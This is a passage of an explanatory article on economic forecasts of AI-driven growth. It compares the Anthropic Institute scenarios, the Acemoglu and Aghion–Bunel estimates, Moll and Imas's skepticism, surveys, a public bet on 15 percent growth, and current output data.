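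Jones and Tonetti partly answer this objection with the computer-industry simulation, which they regard as an extreme case. Jones also points to self-driving cars, which have taken more than 20 years to develop since a 2005 desert race for driverless vehicles. But he does not expect the effects to stay small. In his article on AI and the economic future, he writes that annual growth could pass 5 percent if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links. The Chinese edition, *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones 2026), notes that he has been on leave from Stanford since 30 June 2026 as a paid employee of Anthropic, which approached him after he had finished the article.

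The two sides disagree about particular jobs. Jones and Tonetti think people will probably still do some tasks for at least several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that economic growth requires. Weak links would still limit growth after that, but most would be things like energy supply, which more human workers could do little to increase.

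## What the models imply for forecasts of AI-driven growth

Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect the American economy to grow by 1.7 to 2 percent a year. Some people at AI companies expect far more, and *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) lists several examples. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has said AI could push growth to something like 10 to 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the coming decade could bring annual growth of 30 percent or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, told people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, in a post that Elon Musk endorsed. The economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas take "doublings" to mean growth of 100 percent a year. They agree that AI's abilities are exploding, but they think 4 to 5 percent growth is a much more reasonable baseline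 for the next 10 to 15 years.

### One formula with different inputs

Economists' forecasts are easier to trace to their assumptions, because several of them start from the same formula:

TFP gain = labour's share of income × share of tasks AI can help with × how often firms use it there × cost saving each time

The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the inputs chosen by Daron Acemoglu (2024), those chosen by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024), and those in three scenarios from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026).

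| | Labour's share | Tasks AI can help with | Use | Saving | TFP gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 53.5 percent | 20 percent | 23 percent | 27 percent | 0.7 percent in 10 years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 57 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 6.8 percent in 10 years |
| Modest scenario | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.7 percent by 2030 |
| Substantial scenario | 60 | 30 | 40 | 0.45 | 3.1 percent by 2030 |
| Extreme scenario | 60 | 50 | 60 | 0.80 | 13.4 percent by 2030 |

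The savings in the three scenarios are logarithms, so 0.45 means that a task costs about 36 percent less, and 0.80 means 55 percent less.

Aghion and Bunel's estimated gain is ten times Acemoglu's because their differences on three inputs multiply. They assume three times as many tasks suitable for AI, about twice as much use of AI in those tasks, and a cost saving one and a half times as large.

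### The Anthropic Institute scenarios

Anton Korinek, Charles I. Jones and three co-authors published their scenarios in September 2026 through the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to Anthropic. They do not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

In their model, AI can do only cognitive work, which employs 62 percent of American workers. AI's abilities and use both grow along S-shaped curves that start from estimates for mid-2026. When firms use AI for a task, it either replaces the worker or makes the worker faster. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, ε, is 0.5, so the tasks left to humans act as weak links that limit output. Automation makes capital more profitable, which attracts investment. Workers who lose cognitive jobs look for other work, and some stay unemployed for a while.

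| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human tasks of 2024 now done with AI | 0 percent | 4 percent | 12 percent | 30 percent |
| GDP above the path without AI | 0 | 1.6 | 8.3 | 32 |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.4 |
| Capital stock above the path without AI | 0 | 2.3 | 13.8 | 56 |
| Capital's share of income | 40 | 40.6 | 43.9 | 54.8 |
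| Unemployment | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 |

Most of the extra output in the two larger scenarios comes from extra capital. In the substantial scenario, TFP is only 3 percent higher, but firms have 14 percent more machines, buildings and computers. The model assumes that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in the price of using it. Korinek and colleagues concede that five years of saving at historical rates would supply less capital than this. They defend the figure by arguing that computing power attracts investors worldwide and takes only a year or two to build.

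The model assumes that investment responds. If it did not respond at all, GDP in the substantial scenario would be only about 2 percent higher under the model's equations, instead of 8 percent. In the extreme scenario, the extra capital is worth about two years of GDP, and firms would have to install most of it after 2027.

Research contributes very little to growth in the model, which uses Jones's equation for new ideas with λ at 1 and β at 2.86. Research receives the same slowly rising share of GDP whether or not AI arrives, so in the extreme scenario research spending by 2030 is about a third higher than it would be without AI. That would eventually make the stock of ideas 10 percent larger, but by 2030 it is only 0.6 percent larger. The growth rate of ideas rises from 1.67 to 2.02 percent a year.

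The website that accompanies the paper, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, describes the extreme scenario as "likely driven by recursively self-improving AI systems". The model does not derive this, because Korinek and his co-authors choose how much AI saves on each task, a number that already includes any self-improvement. New ideas in the model never lead to more automation, so it cannot produce the explosive growth that Davidson, Korinek and others found possible in networks of innovating sectors. The authors therefore regard their estimate of AI's effect through research as a lower bound.

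The 15 percent growth rate is thus a large level effect concentrated in a few years. Extending the model's equations past 2030, which the paper does not do, gives a rough idea of how long that growth could last. If AI did all cognitive work at the productivity it reaches in 2030 in the extreme scenario, and displaced workers had found new jobs, output would be about 2.35 times what it would have been without AI. Output in 2030 is already 1.32 times the no-AI level, so growth of 15 percent a year would close the remaining gap in about four years. For growth to continue at that rate, AI would have to keep getting better at each task, robots would have to take over physical work, or research would have to speed up much more than it does in the model.

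The economists also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. The median respondent expected AI to match skilled professionals at six of eight listed tasks by 2030, and expected people to use it for 40 percent of the work it could do. About 30 percent thought AI would save no time even on suitable tasks, while 49 percent thought it would at least halve the time. With the median answers as inputs, the model gives results close to the substantial scenario. The economists did not ask respondents to forecast GDP, so the 8 percent gain is the model's result rather than a public prediction.

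Anthropic has an interest in how much people expect from AI, and the scenarios appeared under its name. According to the journal's disclosure, Jones had finished his essay on AI and the economic future before Anthropic approached him, but the scenarios came out after he had joined the company.

### Why Moll and Imas expect less

Moll and Imas suggest that forecasters first ask how much richer people will be in 15 years, then work out the growth rate this requires. Becoming twice as rich in that time requires growth of only 4.7 percent a year. Becoming ten times as rich requires 16.6 percent, a rate that would make people a hundred times as rich in 30 years. Since growth would take time to speed up, it would have to exceed these averages in later years.

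Calculating the level of output that a growth forecast implies is a good check on whether the forecaster has understood compounding, but a level that looks absurd is weak evidence against fast growth. Between 1500 and 1800, world output grew by about 0.4 percent a year, or 22 percent in half a century. Someone in 1800 who thought in levels would have found a sevenfold increase in 50 years absurd, yet output grew that much between 1950 and 2000.

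Their main argument doesn't depend on intuition. They accept that a standard textbook model can produce explosive growth, because once machines replace workers, a shortage of labour no longer limits what additional machines can produce. But they argue that the real economy would have to meet five conditions at once:

- Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that machines produce.
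- Someone buys the output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
- Cyberattacks using AI do not destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

The condition on spending is another form of the weak-link argument. As automated goods get cheaper, people may spend more of their income on things machines cannot easily supply. Moll and Imas mention messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and "relational goods", where the human relationship is part of what the customer wants. This pattern has already appeared with computers, whose share of business income has fallen even as they have spread everywhere.

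Who would buy the output is a serious question for the extreme scenario. Total labour income there is only 0.5 percent higher than without AI, so nearly all the additional income goes to owners of capital, who would have to spend or invest it fast enough to keep firms expanding. Korinek and his co-authors acknowledge that their model leaves out the possibility that displaced workers cut their spending and deepen the disruption.

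However, the extreme scenario also suggests that the list is too strict. Growth reaches 15 percent in that scenario with almost no contribution from faster research, so a few years of double-digit growth don't require explosive technological progress. Such progress would matter much more for keeping growth that high through the 2030s.

Moll and Imas think AI insiders may be extrapolating from their own surroundings to the whole economy. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two groups may differ less in their beliefs about AI than in the beliefs they started with.

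### Surveys and a bet

People who work at AI companies do not all share their leaders' expectations. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and GDP growth of 2.5 percent a year. Roughly four in five respondents in each group expected little change in the world between 2026 and the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026).

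The $44 trillion in that headline comes from Jack Clark of Anthropic, who described it as possible under singularity-like conditions. The figure looks very much like the extreme scenario expressed in dollars. American GDP was about $29 trillion in 2024, and in that scenario it grows by 49 percent by 2030, which gives just under $44 trillion.

Moll has also bet on his view. The terms, published as *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), require real American GDP per person to rise at least 15 percent above its previous peak within a year, in any quarter up to the end of 2033. Measuring from the peak excludes rebounds from recessions. Only humans count as persons, even if official statistics later include AI systems.

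In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet $60,000 on fast growth against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho. These odds are fair if fast growth has a 20 percent chance, so MacAskill's side presumably thinks the chance is higher and Moll's side thinks it is lower. By November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had joined MacAskill's side and Moll's possible loss had doubled to $80,000, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026).

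The same article lists Robin Hanson among the skeptics of fast growth. This fits his published forecasts, which put the next growth mode in the second half of this century or later.

Of the three Anthropic Institute scenarios, only the extreme one would win the bet for MacAskill. Its 15.4 percent is a logarithmic rate, equivalent to an ordinary growth rate of about 16.6 percent, and adjusting for population growth would lower that by only a few tenths of a point. The substantial scenario, at 5.4 percent, falls far short.

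### A return to trend or a new growth mode

The table compares the forecasts with growth of 2 percent a year, at which an economy doubles in 35 years.

| Forecast | Growth per year | Doubling time | Speed-up over 2 percent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median in the institute's survey | 2.5 percent | 28 years | 1.25 times |
| Moll and Imas | 4 to 5 percent | 14 to 18 years | 2 to 2.5 times |
| Substantial scenario | 5.4 percent | 13 years | 2.7 times |
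| Threshold in the bet | 15 percent | 5 years | 7 times |
| Aschenbrenner | 30 percent | 2.6 years | 13 times |
| Douglas | 100 percent | 1 year | 35 times |
| Hanson's next mode | | 2 weeks | about 900 times |

The survey's median forecast of 2.5 percent GDP growth is little more than a return to trend. If the labour force grows 0.33 percent a year, as Korinek and his co-authors assume, that means growth of about 2.2 percent per worker, roughly as fast as Americans' incomes have risen for 150 years. The official long-run forecast of 1.7 percent GDP growth implies only 1.4 percent per worker, so AI would just make up the difference.

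In Jones's pessimistic scenario, AI keeps growth at 2 percent for a while longer, as electricity and computers may have done before it. He attributes half of past growth to rising education, rising employment and better use of talent. If all three stopped contributing, AI would have to add a percentage point a year to keep incomes growing at their old rate.

The modest scenario adds only 0.4 percentage points to growth. It also starts from 2 percent GDP growth without AI, which the model sustains by letting the share of GDP spent on research rise every year. In Jones's theory, this kind of growth is temporary. If growth slowed as his theory predicts during the modest scenario, total growth would be below 2 percent despite AI.

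Growth of 4 to 5 percent would do much more than offset the slowdown. American GDP grew 4.7 percent in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom, and Moll and Imas have in mind roughly that rate every year for over a decade. Even that would be far from a new growth mode. World growth sped up tenfold between the centuries before 1800 and the late twentieth century, and of the forecasts by people in the AI industry, only those of 30 percent or more would match that speed-up.

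Even a yearly doubling would be a smaller speed-up than Hanson's pattern requires, which is more than a hundredfold. It would also be somewhat smaller than the speed-up from farming to industry, which was 45-fold if industry's doubling time is 20 years. Still, an economy that doubled every year throughout the 2030s would surely count as a new mode, despite the smaller jump.

A growth mode also has to last. World output doubled more than seven times during both the hunting and farming modes. At 15 percent a year, seven doublings take 35 years, but growth in the extreme scenario runs out after little more than one doubling unless another source of growth takes over. A quarter that settled the bet in MacAskill's favour would therefore be historic, but it would not show that a new mode had begun.

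Jones expects an outcome between his two scenarios over the next 25 to 30 years. He thinks AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

### What output data show so far

AI has affected American GDP mainly through spending on data centres and through the stock market. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate both effects. Data centre construction is among the largest peacetime investment booms in American history, but it has raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent because firms import most of the equipment, and imports don't add to GDP. The total effect is about 0.6 percent when it includes the rise in share prices, which encourages people to spend more.

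EconoTimes cites a much larger figure, from a report that AI-related investment contributed 1.39 percentage points to growth in the year to September 2026. Figures for investment's contribution often include spending on imports, which has to be subtracted separately. They also leave out the effect of higher interest rates, which discourage other investment such as housing. Furman includes this effect. His estimate is therefore a better guide to how different the economy would be without the boom, though it comes from a single model.

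None of this is evidence that AI has made workers more productive. Furman believes a small productivity gain has begun, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". In late November, the economist Justin Wolfers was still waiting for AI's productivity boom (*AI Won't Fix Our Debt*, 2026).

The formula behind the scenarios explains why rapid progress in AI can leave so little trace. Korinek and his co-authors estimate that in mid-2026 AI could help with 14 percent of tasks and that people used it for 10 percent of that work. AI was therefore involved in only 1.4 percent of all human tasks. With a saving of 0.35, the gain in TFP since 2024 is

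0.6 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.35 = 0.003

or 0.3 percent in total, too little to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. If AI became able to help with all cognitive work tomorrow, and the saving more than doubled to 0.80, the gain would still be only 3 percent as long as people used it for a tenth of that work.

AI use takes time to spread because firms have to reorganise. Zhao (2026), in *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*, reports a September talk at Harvard by Peter McCrory, an Anthropic economist and co-author of the scenarios. McCrory said large firms often keep the information a model needs in separate, protected systems, and experiments are expensive before they pay off. Measured productivity can therefore stagnate or even fall before it rises, a pattern economists call a J-curve. He estimated from the time users save on tasks that current models could eventually add 1.8 percentage points to annual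 labour productivity growth.

AI's economic contribution is also hard to measure in official statistics. According to the IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026), GDP includes the huge spending on data centres but often treats the cost of training models as a running expense instead of an investment. So it can overstate AI's immediate contribution while missing its wider effects on productivity. Conversable Economist adds that medical research using AI could matter more to people than any effect on growth.

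All three scenarios pass through the same point in mid-2026 and diverge almost entirely after 2027, so the absence of a boom in 2026 is weak evidence against even the extreme scenario.

### Measurements that would tell the models apart

The pace of automation should give an early signal. In the extreme scenario, AI fully automates about 27 percent of 2024's human tasks by 2030, up from roughly 1 percent in mid-2026. This requires automating about 8.6 percent of the remaining tasks each year, compared with 2.4 percent in the substantial scenario and 0.4 percent in the modest one. Jones and Tonetti estimate past rates of 1.7 percent for the whole business sector and about 4 percent for the computer industry. The comparison is rough, because the scenarios weight tasks by pay and count only automation by AI. Still, the substantial scenario needs only somewhat faster automation than in the past,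 while the extreme one needs the whole economy to automate about twice as fast as the computer industry has.

Capital's share of income would show whether automation is overcoming the limits that weak links place on growth. The share falls when machines get cheaper but take over few new tasks, and rises when they take over tasks quickly. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation of past trends, it settles at about 36 percent in the long run. By 2030 it reaches 44 percent in the substantial scenario and 55 percent in the extreme one. A rise would not prove that automation is speeding up, since a temporary shortage of chips could also make capital more profitable.

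TFP is a poor guide to whether research has sped up sharply. In the extreme scenario, TFP grows 7.3 percent in one year, but nearly all of that comes from cheaper cognitive work and hardly any from new ideas. A better test would repeat what Bloom and his co-authors did for chips and crops, but count AI labour and computing power as part of research effort. With enough years of data, this could show whether β is below λ, in which case each advance in research would speed up the next. The Anthropic Institute's model leaves out that possibility.
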